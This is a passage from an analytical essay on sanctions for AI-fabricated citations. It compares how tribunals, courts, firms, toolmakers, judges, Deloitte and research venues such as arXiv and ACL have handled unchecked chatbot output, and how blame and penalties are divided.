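Crabill also agreed with the regulator on a suspension of a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days if he completed two years of probation. The agreement mentioned that his brother had died by suicide the day before he started his job, according to Law360's *Colo. Atty Suspended For Using 'Sham' ChatGPT Case Law*. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases* (2023), the main problem looked like the cover-up.

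Nebraska attorney Greg Lake denied using AI to write an appeal brief in a divorce case, although 57 of its 63 citations contained errors, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). He told the state's Supreme Court that he had filed the wrong draft. The court did not believe him, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company. In March 2026 the court struck out the brief, dismissed his client's appeal and referred him to the state's disciplinary counsel, without deciding whether he had used AI. In April it suspended him "until further notice". *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026) reports that he had admitted using AI by then. His suspension is hard to compare with a fixed term because it could last for weeks or for years.

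Another Nebraska lawyer surrendered his licence in June 2026 after disciplinary counsel accused him of deliberately fabricating correspondence and judicial decisions while representing a client (Nebraska Supreme Court, *State ex rel. Counsel for Dis. v. Hamilton*, 2026).

### Lawyers who admitted it

None of the four states that disciplined Matthew Reeves, the Alabama lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn*, suspended him. He had admitted his error and, two days after the judge sanctioned him, reported himself in every state where he held a licence, according to Darby. He also worked with the opposing lawyer to develop a course for law students on the risks of AI. He asked Oklahoma not to add to his earlier sanctions, citing the consequences he had already faced, but the request failed, according to The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI ‘Hallucination’ Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026).

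A solicitor in the Australian state of Victoria also kept his right to practise. He had given a family court a list of non-existent cases that his legal software had produced, and he apologised when the judge could not find them. In August 2025 the state's regulator varied his licence so that he can no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and must work as an employee under supervision for two years. For someone who owned a firm, that may be a heavier penalty than a short suspension. It also addresses the original fault more directly, because another lawyer now oversees his work.

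In Ontario, Shahryar Mazaheri did much the same as Kumar. The Law Society Tribunal had suspended his licence in November 2024 while it dealt with allegations of mortgage fraud. Representing himself, he asked the tribunal to lift the suspension and, in a second motion, to exclude the regulator's evidence. He used the chatbot Grok to write four documents. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law* reports that these cited non-existent decisions and misused real ones, and that the tribunal called the result "gibberish". When the errors came to light, Mazaheri admitted that he had not checked the output, apologised and promised not to use the tool again.

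The tribunal ordered Mazaheri to pay the regulator's full costs of CA$31,150. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who believes this is the largest Canadian costs order over fabricated citations. But the tribunal would have awarded most of the money anyway because both motions failed, and it increased the amount because of the fake authorities. It made no finding of misconduct. The order therefore does not show that Ontario would treat Kumar's conduct more leniently than England did. Mazaheri filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Law Society Tribunal's record of his proceedings.

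An early correction can sometimes prevent a disciplinary case from starting. In *Benjamin v. State*, in August 2026, Maryland's appeal court declined to refer a lawyer to the state's disciplinary body. ComplexDiscovery lists four reasons: the lawyer had tried to correct the errors before the other side filed its brief, the errors included no invented cases, the other side claimed no harm, and the lawyer's brief was older than the state's leading decision on AI. Because the court had four reasons, the correction may not have been decisive. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a federal case in Oregon, a lawyer's prompt correction also helped to avoid a sanction.

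### What drives severity?

The table lists the main cases from the heaviest outcome to the lightest. The order is approximate because an open-ended suspension could turn out longer or shorter than a fixed one.

| Lawyer | State of mind | Repetition | Candour | Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, England | Admitted recklessness; no allegation of dishonesty | Yes, the day after a warning | Admitted using AI, in an email with new errors | No client involved; misled the tribunal and regulator | Struck off |
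| Neusom, Florida | Bad faith in related conduct | Yes, over many filings | Left fakes uncorrected | Burden on courts and opponents | Two-year suspension |
| Lake, Nebraska | Not decided | One brief, 57 faulty citations | Denied using AI; gave an excuse the court disbelieved | Client lost the appeal | Suspension with no fixed end |
| Lee, Ontario | "Reckless" when filing, then knowing lies | One document, several lies | Confessed under pressure from the regulator | Client's urgent motion relied on fakes | Six-month suspension |
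| Crabill, Colorado | Unchecked citations, then a knowing lie | One motion, one lie to the judge | Silent at first; confessed after six days | Client's motion relied on fakes | 90 days served, then probation |
| Solicitor in Victoria | Did not check | No | Apologised | Disrupted a family hearing | Two years' supervised practice |
| Reeves, Alabama | "Recklessness in the extreme" | Two motions within a week | Admitted it and reported himself | Extra work for the opponent and court | Public reprimands |
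| Mazaheri, Ontario | Said he trusted the tool in good faith | Four documents | Admitted it and apologised | No client involved; extra work for the regulator | Costs only; no misconduct finding |

Neither the number of errors nor the harm to clients explains these outcomes. Kumar misused four real cases and had no client, yet he received the heaviest sanction, while Reeves filed five false citations and received a reprimand. Under a tariff like Oregon's, they would have paid similar amounts.

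Lying explains more of the difference in penalties. Lake, Lee and Crabill gave false or unbelievable explanations, and all three lost the right to practise for a time. Reeves and the Victorian solicitor did not, and both still practise. But lying to a judge is a serious offence whatever the lie concerns. A lawyer who invented a law student to explain a missed deadline would also risk suspension. Much of the penalty in Lee's and Crabill's cases was therefore for dishonesty, so it shows little about how they would have been punished for unchecked citations alone.

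Repetition after a warning is different because it makes the error itself more blameworthy. A first fake citation may come from someone who does not know that AI invents sources. When Kumar repeated the act in his second filing on 9 April, he knew the risk, because the SRA had told him about it the day before.

These few cases cannot show how much weight each factor carries, because they come from seven legal systems and two of the lawyers had committed other serious misconduct. A lawyer who negotiates a penalty may also do better than one who contests it, even if their conduct is equally bad. Lee and Crabill each agreed on a suspension with the regulator, while Kumar, who had no lawyer, argued for a suspension and lost.

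A larger study, *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026), found a similar pattern. It reviewed 100 recent US matters involving lawyers, taken from Charlotin's database, and covered court sanctions as well as discipline. The main analysis included only cases with a final outcome and enough information about how the lawyer had responded. The seriousness of the original error set the baseline for the consequences, and nearly every highly significant error led to serious ones. Serious consequences were substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or added new errors, and markedly less common when lawyers admitted the problem promptly.

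Some of that difference may come from the severity of the errors rather than the candour. A lawyer with two bad citations has less to lose by confessing than one with 57, so prompt confessions may be more common in mild cases. On the other hand, the database contains only matters that led to a decision, so it omits lawyers who corrected a mistake early enough that no judge had to rule on it. They may have benefited most from being honest.

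### Does rewarding candour make anyone check?

Greatly reducing the penalty for lawyers who admit a fabrication rewards what they do after someone has found it, when it is too late to check. Suppose a tribunal suspends lawyers for six months if they lie about a fabricated case and reprimands them if they admit it. A lawyer deciding whether to check her citations knows that if someone notices a fake, she can admit it, so she risks only a reprimand by not checking. The threat of suspension discourages her from lying later but gives her hardly any extra reason to check now.

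Lee's case complicates this a little. She told her regulator that she had lied out of embarrassment and shock, so lawyers cannot be sure they will behave well when a judge confronts them. But few people deciding whether to check a citation will think about how they might panic months later.

Candour is also easy to fake. Lee's letter to Myers, which Barry Sookman (2025) reproduces, asked him to accept her explanation and promised that the error would never happen again. Myers dropped the contempt charge because of the steps she had taken and the publicity she had already suffered. Her explanation was false, but this came out only when an investigator with legal powers demanded names. She then confessed to Myers, who passed the contempt case to Ontario's attorney general. Kumar, by contrast, was open about using AI in his first apology but continued to rely on it. Before giving credit for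 candour, a court could ask for the chat history, confirm who prepared the document, and check the corrected citations itself.

Tribunals still have good reasons to give lighter penalties to lawyers who admit the error. An early admission saves the opponent money and removes fake cases from the record before anyone else relies on them. If honest and dishonest lawyers received the same penalty, a lawyer who found a fake case in her own brief would do best to say nothing and hope no one noticed.

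That last argument is strongest when nobody else has noticed the problem. Crabill knew about his fakes before the hearing, and a large, well-known discount might have persuaded him to tell the court, which might otherwise have missed them. An admission is less useful once the opponent has listed the fakes, as in Reeves's case, because it mainly saves an argument about whether they exist. Tribunals could reasonably give a large discount for admitting fakes before anyone else notices them and a small one for admitting them afterwards.

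Tribunals could also assess the checking separately. Artigliere's 2026 article revises the four pillars that he and Hamilton had proposed. It drops deterrence as a separate pillar and adds "verification and process failures", which covers what the lawyer did to check the AI's output before filing and whether supervision or training broke down. Under that heading, a lawyer who looked up nine citations out of ten would do better than one who looked up none, even if both confessed equally quickly. The disciplinary cases so far give little idea of how much better, because Kumar, Lee, Crabill and Reeves had not checked the AI's citations at all.

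## How is blame divided among drafter, signer, supervisor, firm and toolmaker?

Kumar wrote and filed his own documents, so there was nobody else to blame. In a law firm, an invented citation may pass through several people before it reaches a judge, and each can say that someone else should have caught it. The signer is responsible for false authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief", as the judge put it in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, but that does not determine how much responsibility anyone else bears.

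### From the tool to the judge

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, the lawyers gave sworn accounts of what each had done. Judge Wilner attached these accounts to his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), so readers can trace the false citations from one person to the next.

The fabricated citations began with a partner at the law firm Ellis George, who was about to start a trial. He gathered notes using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI search and Google's Gemini, and emailed an outline to a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. He knew the state bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to double-check sources. An associate at K&L Gates drafted the brief. He verified the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but not the ones in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and assumed the partner had already checked them. A K&L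 Gates partner commented on the draft and presumed that a citation check would come before filing. The Ellis George partner assumed that somebody had done one, but nobody had.

State Farm's lawyers could not warn Wilner in their own brief, because both sides filed at the same time. Wilner found some of the authorities persuasive, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that they did not exist. He wrote that the fakes had almost ended up in a judicial order. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way.

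Checking would have been cheap at every stage. If it takes five minutes to look up a case and compare the quotation, one person could have checked all 27 citations in two and a quarter hours. At $254 an hour, the average rate in Eaton's case, that would have cost $572. Wilner's fees for dealing with the problem came to about $26,100, more than 45 times as much. The Ellis George partner could have checked most easily, since he was passing on only some of the 27 citations and knew that AI had helped to find them, while everyone after him had more citations to check and less reason to suspect any of them.

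Opponents are an unreliable last check against fabrications. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), the opponent identified the fabrications in a reply brief within five days. But in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 dispute over legal fees, both sides filed briefs citing non-existent cases. Neither side seems to have noticed the other's fake citations, and all four lawyers learned about their own from the judge.

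### Three ways to split the bill

Wilner called the *Lacey* episode "a collective debacle" and made the two firms jointly liable for $31,100, which covered his own fees and $5,000 of the defence's fees. The defence could collect the whole sum from either firm, and the firms had to agree their shares between themselves. Wilner also threw out the briefs, but he did not penalise the individual lawyers, because he thought their admissions were full and sincere.

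Kelly Rankin, a federal judge in Wyoming, instead divided the blame person by person in *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), a family's lawsuit over a fire. Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at the national firm Morgan & Morgan, had drafted a motion about what evidence the jury should hear. He uploaded it to the firm's own AI platform with instructions such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". Eight of the nine cases cited in the filed version did not exist. It carried the electronic signatures of Ayala, his supervisor Michael Morgan, and Taly Goody, the local counsel (a lawyer admitted to practise in a court who sponsors visiting lawyers there). Apparently, neither Morgan nor Goody had received a copy before it was filed.

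Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each and, like Castel in *Mata*, did not accept trust in an experienced colleague as an excuse. He added that just reading the motion would have raised suspicions. The citations to the fake cases gave no page numbers for the points they supposedly supported, and only a year where a citation copied from Westlaw or Lexis would give the full date.

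In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient towards local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Local counsel, who was not sanctioned, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

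The less involved lawyers' share of the blame can vary considerably, as two other cases show. In *Lexos*, the Kansas patent case, the court fined the lawyer who took responsibility $5,000 and two colleagues $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). In *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery case, the judge found that local counsel had wilfully failed to "meaningfully participate" despite a warning, according to UIC Law Library.

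| Case | Lawyers held mainly responsible | Other lawyers | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Nothing | Nothing | $31,100, shared by two firms |
| *Wadsworth* | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each for the supervisor and local counsel | Nothing |
| Delaware, November 2026 | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers | Local counsel in breach, but not fined | None reported |
| *Lexos* | $5,000, loss of admission to the court, and referral | $3,000 each for two colleagues | One colleague had to certify internal procedures |
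| *Couvrette* | $15,500 fine and over $80,000 in fees | Over $14,000 in fees for local counsel | None reported |

Rankin's split makes sense if blame depends on what each person knew. Ayala knew that AI had supplied the cases. Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, swore that he had not known and would have required full verification if he had. The split is harder to defend if the fault lies in the signature. If Morgan and Goody let Ayala sign for them, they certified an inquiry they knew they had not made, as Reeves did in Alabama. On that view, all three committed the same violation, and Ayala's extra penalty has to be for putting the fake cases in the motion.

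The Delaware judge's leniency also has a drawback, because visiting lawyers have less reason to send their drafts early if late arrival excuses local counsel. Courts require local counsel so that a lawyer they know will answer for the visitors. Local counsel who receives a brief at the last minute has reason to ask for more time or refuse to sign. Courts can reasonably reward a lawyer for not shifting the blame, but a reduced fine can do that too. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes a local counsel who paid $1,000 after his firm gave the court an AI policy and he volunteered to give up local counsel work for 12 months.

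*Withers* shows that local counsel can check citations. After the judge raised the fake cases, Shauncey Ridgeway, local counsel for one side, had every citation in her client's filings reviewed, which turned up more errors, including a fake quotation. The judge held that the two lawyers who had drafted the briefs with AI bore "a higher degree of responsibility", but that all four lawyers had broken Rule 11. Even after her sanctions hearing, the drafter on Ridgeway's side, Kathleen Wilson, filed two more documents with invented authorities in another court two months later.

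### Is a careless supervisor worse than a careless drafter?

Rankin fined the supervisor a third of what the drafter had to pay. The UK's Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) takes a harsher view of supervisors. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), three judges wrote that a supervisor who fails to keep false citations out of a junior's work "is likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who fails to check their own.

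Zubair Rasheed, a solicitor with fifteen years' practice, was responsible for regulatory compliance at his firm. In June 2025 the firm challenged a visa refusal, and a judge could not match four of the authorities it cited to real cases that supported the argument. Rasheed said that a "part-time trainee lawyer", Waheed Malik, had written the arguments. At the hearing he called Malik a "very junior caseworker", and under questioning he revealed that Malik was his brother. Rasheed had not checked the document before filing. He blamed this on their mother's illness, but the medical evidence dated from August. The tribunal referred him to the SRA.

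The judges thought it made no difference whether the errors were made by "a hapless trainee or by ChatGPT". A lawyer who does not check their own work fails the tribunal, the public and the client, as does a supervisor who does not check a junior's work, and the supervisor also fails to train the junior. The tribunal has since changed its claim form to make the signing lawyer vouch for every authority.

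This ranking compares two responsible lawyers in different cases, so it does not mean that Rasheed was more to blame than Malik. It fits the outcome in *Ayinde*, where the court cleared the paralegal who had sent a misleading letter on her supervisor's instructions.

One objection is that whoever used the tool knows most about the risk. A lawyer who pastes a chatbot's text into a brief knows where it came from, while a supervisor may see only a tidy draft with correctly formatted citations. The drafter may well be reckless and the supervisor merely negligent, and recklessness normally deserves more blame. The tribunal counted how many duties each lawyer broke but said little about what each one knew.

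The objection is strong when the drafter is experienced but weaker when the drafter is a novice, who may know that a chatbot wrote the text without knowing that chatbots invent cases. The supervisor should know of that danger, and can find out by asking whether a chatbot was used for a document. In *Lacey*, Wilner noted that the K&L Gates lawyers never asked the partner whether he had used AI.

A supervisor's failure can also affect more than one case. Rasheed said at different times that his brother had worked on two, three or four other matters, and the tribunal thought it very likely that some of those also contained false citations. This risk justifies the tribunal's severity better than the duty to train does, because an uncorrected junior can repeat the same mistake in every file.

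These points suggest that the supervisor's share should rise as the junior's experience falls. It was reasonable to fine Morgan less than Ayala, who was lead counsel and had 15 years' experience. Malik had a law diploma from 15 or 20 years earlier and had spent only a few months at the firm, so Rasheed had good reason to expect mistakes, and reading the draft was the obvious way to find them.

### Should an AI policy reduce the firm's share?

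Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances". Castel applied that rule in *Mata*, but other judges have spared the firm. Rankin did not penalise Morgan & Morgan because it had trained its staff not to use the AI platform as Ayala did. After he ordered an explanation of the fake cases, the firm also added a box that users must click to acknowledge the need to verify, and he reasoned that he would probably have ordered something similar. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) summarises another ruling that penalised a lawyer but not the firm.

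Several firms had rules or training that failed for different reasons:

- Morgan & Morgan trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the AI platform in November 2024. In January 2025 he used it for the motion, and he later said he had thought it fully capable of researching and drafting briefs.
- K&L Gates blocked specialist AI tools for lawyers who had not taken its training. Neither of the K&L Gates lawyers who gave statements had access, but the AI's research reached them in an email from another firm.
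- Butler Snow, the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, had the rules on permission and checking that Reeves ignored.

Rasheed told the tribunal that his firm's staff had no means of using AI. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. In a second case decided in the same judgment, an immigration adviser thought he had probably picked up a fake case by clicking on Google's "AI Mode" without realising it. The judges tried Google's AI themselves, rewording the same question, and its answers attributed the non-existent case to several different panels of real judges.

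Firms can fairly argue that no policy stops someone determined to ignore it, and that they have less reason to adopt one if it earns them no credit. But a policy takes little work to write, and the firm keeps the profit from faster work. A firm, unlike a junior lawyer, can also hold every brief until a second person has looked up the citations. Nothing in the accounts of these three firms suggests that any of them did this. Butler Snow told the drafter to check, but a drafter who had used AI to save time was the person most likely to skip the check.

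A useful test of a policy is whether it would have caught the fake citation if everyone except the person at fault had followed it. None of the three policies passes. Training and warnings are still a good reason to punish a firm less than one that did nothing, but a poor reason to leave its opponent with the bill. Morgan & Morgan did not try to do that. After the judge's order, Morgan telephoned the other side and offered to pay all the fees connected with the motion.

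### What does the toolmaker owe?

Morgan & Morgan both employed the lawyer and ran the AI platform, but most firms buy their tools from outside. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a clean 40-year record, used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, to write two briefs for a man appealing his sentence. A staff member uploaded documents from the case, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and Howe worked on the main brief for another six hours. It still contained three invented quotations and misrepresented two real cases. The file he sent to the court was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

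In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit refused to pay the lawyer, Howe, for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. The court held that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong, even one from a trusted legal technology company. It also faulted Howe for relying on staff to supervise the AI's work. It ordered nothing against Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

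The court cited *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues tested specialist research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time, although LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since. The figures also include wrong answers as well as invented cases, so they can't be compared with the per-citation rates that Liu and colleagues measured. But specialist tools were still producing fakes well after 2024. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a Pennsylvania case in which eight fake citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

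One economic argument for making toolmakers pay something is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Thomson Reuters holds the full text of the cases that Howe misquoted. Its software could compare each quotation with the opinion before showing it to the user, which would have caught all three of Howe's fakes. One such improvement would protect every customer, while lawyers have to repeat their checks for every brief.

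The argument for blaming the toolmaker is weaker for misstated holdings. Howe's brief described one case as reversing a sentence increase that the court had upheld. Finding that error requires understanding the opinion, which the lawyer is better placed to do than the toolmaker. The toolmaker's share of the blame should be added to the lawyer's without reducing it. Otherwise, buying an expensive tool would give lawyers a reason to check less.

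The vendor usually pays nothing at present. Rule 11 allows penalties only against lawyers, law firms and parties, so a lawyer who wants the vendor to contribute would have to sue, and the contract is likely to be an obstacle. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for individuals, for example, require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using it and cap the company's liability at $100 or the last year's fees, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240, which is less than the average hourly rate in Eaton's case.

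*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia, suggests that warnings can help a toolmaker even against someone who never agreed to its terms. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned that output could be wrong and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. A lawyer who saw similar warnings and filed the text anyway would probably have a weaker claim against the toolmaker than Walters had.

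Toolmakers may still lose some reputation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* lists Howe's case under the headline "Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations". That may worry a company that markets its products as reliable, but it does not compensate anyone for the work the quotations caused.

### Is the lawyer a "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

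One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led them to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and no instrument directly showed the valve's position.

Howe, by contrast, had full control over what he filed, even though he could not control what CoCounsel wrote. He spent six hours on the draft and had Westlaw, where he could have opened each case and searched for the quotation. The same goes for Ayala, whose other filings in the case suggested he had access to Westlaw. Elish's idea is a reason to ask more of toolmakers, but it does not excuse a lawyer who could have looked up the case.

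It fits better when someone else decides how much time there is to check. Suppose a firm gives a junior lawyer an AI draft with 40 citations and an hour to finish it. At five minutes each, checking the citations would take three hours and 20 minutes. The junior could refuse to file the draft, but that might put their job at risk. If a court fined only the junior, the firm would keep the money it saved by allowing too little time to check. The box that Morgan & Morgan added raises a similar concern. A user who clicks it has less excuse for not checking, but the box doesn't give them more time or help them find a fake citation.

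Clients have even less control. Farris, who had a court-appointed lawyer, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Wilner wrote that Lacey was "clearly not at fault", but she lost her request for documents. The Wadsworths' lawyers withdrew the motion, and Rankin thought this had essentially deprived the family of the chance to make valid requests about the evidence. The courts blamed none of these clients, but each was harmed by the lack of a check that they had no practical way to make themselves.

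## What happens to experts, judges, consultants and researchers who do the same?

Lawyers need a licence to work and have to answer to the judge in front of them. Expert witnesses, judges, consultants and researchers have also passed on sources that an AI made up, usually because nobody checked them. The consequences depended heavily on who noticed and what power that person had.

### *Kohls v. Ellison*

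Minnesota restricts the use of deepfakes (realistic but fake images or recordings) to influence elections. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson sued to block the law, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended it with written evidence from two academics. One was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who directs the university's Social Media Lab. His declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

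He had drafted it with help from GPT-4o. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that he typed "cite" in brackets where he meant to add references later, including one to an article of his own, and did not notice that the model had filled the gaps with invented references.

The plaintiffs' lawyers found the fake citations, and Hancock admitted them when Ellison's office asked. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided in January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that he had not cited fake sources on purpose and that the state's lawyers had not known about them. She did not fine him, but she excluded all of his evidence and did not let the state substitute a corrected version. She was particularly troubled that he normally used software to check references in journal articles but had not done so for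 a sworn document.

A lawyer with an equally innocent explanation might have escaped any penalty, at least where the judge must find bad faith before imposing one. Experts have a weaker claim to that protection. A judge can look up a case that a lawyer cites, but she hears from an expert because she lacks his knowledge, so she has to be able to trust him to be careful. Provinzino did not justify exclusion by reliability alone, however, and also wrote that the consequences for an expert "should be no different" from those for lawyers.

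Minnesota bore most of the loss, since it had to do without one of its two experts because of an error its lawyers had not known about. Provinzino wrote that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

That question would not have helped in a Washington case described in NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026), because the lawyer was the source of the problem. She conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools, which she claimed not to understand how to use. The experts apparently checked nothing. The court excluded a report that her client was relying on to oppose a request for judgment without a trial.

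### Two federal judges

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his ruling. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of their letter, Neals had attributed to the defendants words they said they had never used, quoted passages that were not in the decisions he cited, and misstated how some cases had ended. Neals withdrew the ruling. In late August he issued a corrected one that reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

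Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a teachers' union's lawsuit against state officials. The order named people who were not parties and referred to sworn statements by people who appeared nowhere in the case. The defendants asked him to correct it, and he replaced it three days later.

Neither judge mentioned AI in his first public explanation. Neals said in his corrected opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft", while Wingate called his errors "clerical". In October Chuck Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, asked both judges about AI. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against rules he had given staff only verbally. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the court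 had released an early draft before the usual review.

The letters are dated a day apart and describe that mistake in almost identical sentences. Neither judge wrote under oath. Greg Lake, the suspended Nebraska lawyer, gave the judges in his case much the same excuse, and they rejected it. Grassley commended Neals and Wingate for their honesty, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

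By then neither judge had announced any penalty for himself. Both wrote that they had taken unspecified "appropriate action" over the junior's conduct. The UK's Upper Tribunal, by contrast, puts more blame on the supervisor. Both judges did improve their procedures. Neals put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. Printing the cases would expose a fake one even if the first clerk ignored every rule.

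### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The final report, dated July 2025, cited books and papers that do not exist. It also included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors and told a journalist, who emailed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August. Letters in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) show that Deloitte apologised at once but described the problem as badly transcribed references. They also show that on 2 September it told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to format citations and summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.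 The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it this.

The department demanded back the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, because the report fell short of professional standards and Deloitte had not followed its own policy of telling clients when it uses AI. Deloitte repaid the money, according to CFO Dive. It corrected the report but stood by the recommendations. In its list of changes, Deloitte included a new note about AI that the department had approved for analysing computer code, but did not mention the AI used for the citations.

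Deloitte refunded about 22% of the contract price, and no one had to decide whether anybody at the firm had been negligent or reckless. In Deloitte (2025), its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised for a failure of review without naming any individual. The Sixth Circuit, by contrast, paid Steven Howe nothing for his CoCounsel-drafted appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Part of that difference is fair, because Deloitte supplied a usable corrected report, while Howe's client needed a new lawyer and new briefs. But Deloitte did not pay a fine, and a firm that risks only part of its fee has limited reason to spend more on checking.

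### Invented references in research

Peer reviewers are mostly volunteers with little time to look up every reference. At least 53 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, had at least one invented reference, according to Jessica (2026) in *Machine learning research is not serious research*. The AI-detection company GPTZero found the references after reviewers had missed them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

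Conferences have since become stricter. In 2026, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted. Its software flagged suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. They treated an invented reference as the same violation whether a person or a model had invented it. Authors can resubmit through the normal process, so they lose time and a place at the conference but may still get the paper published.

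ICLR, another machine-learning conference, also rejects such papers, but only when an organiser has found concrete evidence, because detection software makes mistakes. Under the same policy, a reviewer who posts a review with invented references can have their own submitted papers rejected.

The harshest rule comes from arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. In May 2026 its moderator Thomas Dietterich announced a one-year ban for every listed author of a paper that contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, according to Economist Writing Every Day. Such evidence includes invented references and a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user. arXiv finds suspect papers through software and readers' complaints (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, some authors can post only work that has already passed peer review,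 typically until they have submitted three such papers.

arXiv's one-year ban lasts twice as long as Jisuh Lee's suspension in Ontario, though a banned researcher can still work and publish in journals. The rule requires proof that nobody checked the reference, but not that anyone knew it was fake. As with a fake case in court, the reference alone doesn't show who failed to check it. But arXiv's code, as quoted by FlowingData (2026), makes each author responsible for all of the contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Someone who contributed one experiment and never saw the reference list can therefore be banned for a year along with the colleague who pasted in the fake reference.

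arXiv makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, which it trusts to identify and punish the person responsible. This makes sense insofar as 3,000 authors can't check each other's references the way five can. But a small team may also know who added the fake, and the announced rule doesn't exempt the others. Enforcement may matter more than the rule's wording. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

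### Who checks, and who can punish?

| Who passed it on | Who noticed | Consequence | Did state of mind matter? | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in *Mata* | Opposing lawyers | $5,000 penalty and letters to the client and judges | Yes, the judge had to find bad faith | The lawyers and their firm |
| Hancock, an expert | Opposing lawyers | Evidence excluded | No | Mainly the state that called him |
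| Neals and Wingate, judges | Lawyers in the case | Orders withdrawn; no announced penalty by October 2025 | Nobody ruled on it | Mainly the parties |
| Deloitte, a consultancy | An academic, through a journalist | Refund of A$97,587 | Nobody ruled on it | The firm |
| Authors at ACL | Software, then organisers | Accepted papers rejected | No | All the authors |
| Authors on arXiv | Software, moderators or readers | One-year ban | No, beyond proof that nobody checked | Usually all the authors |

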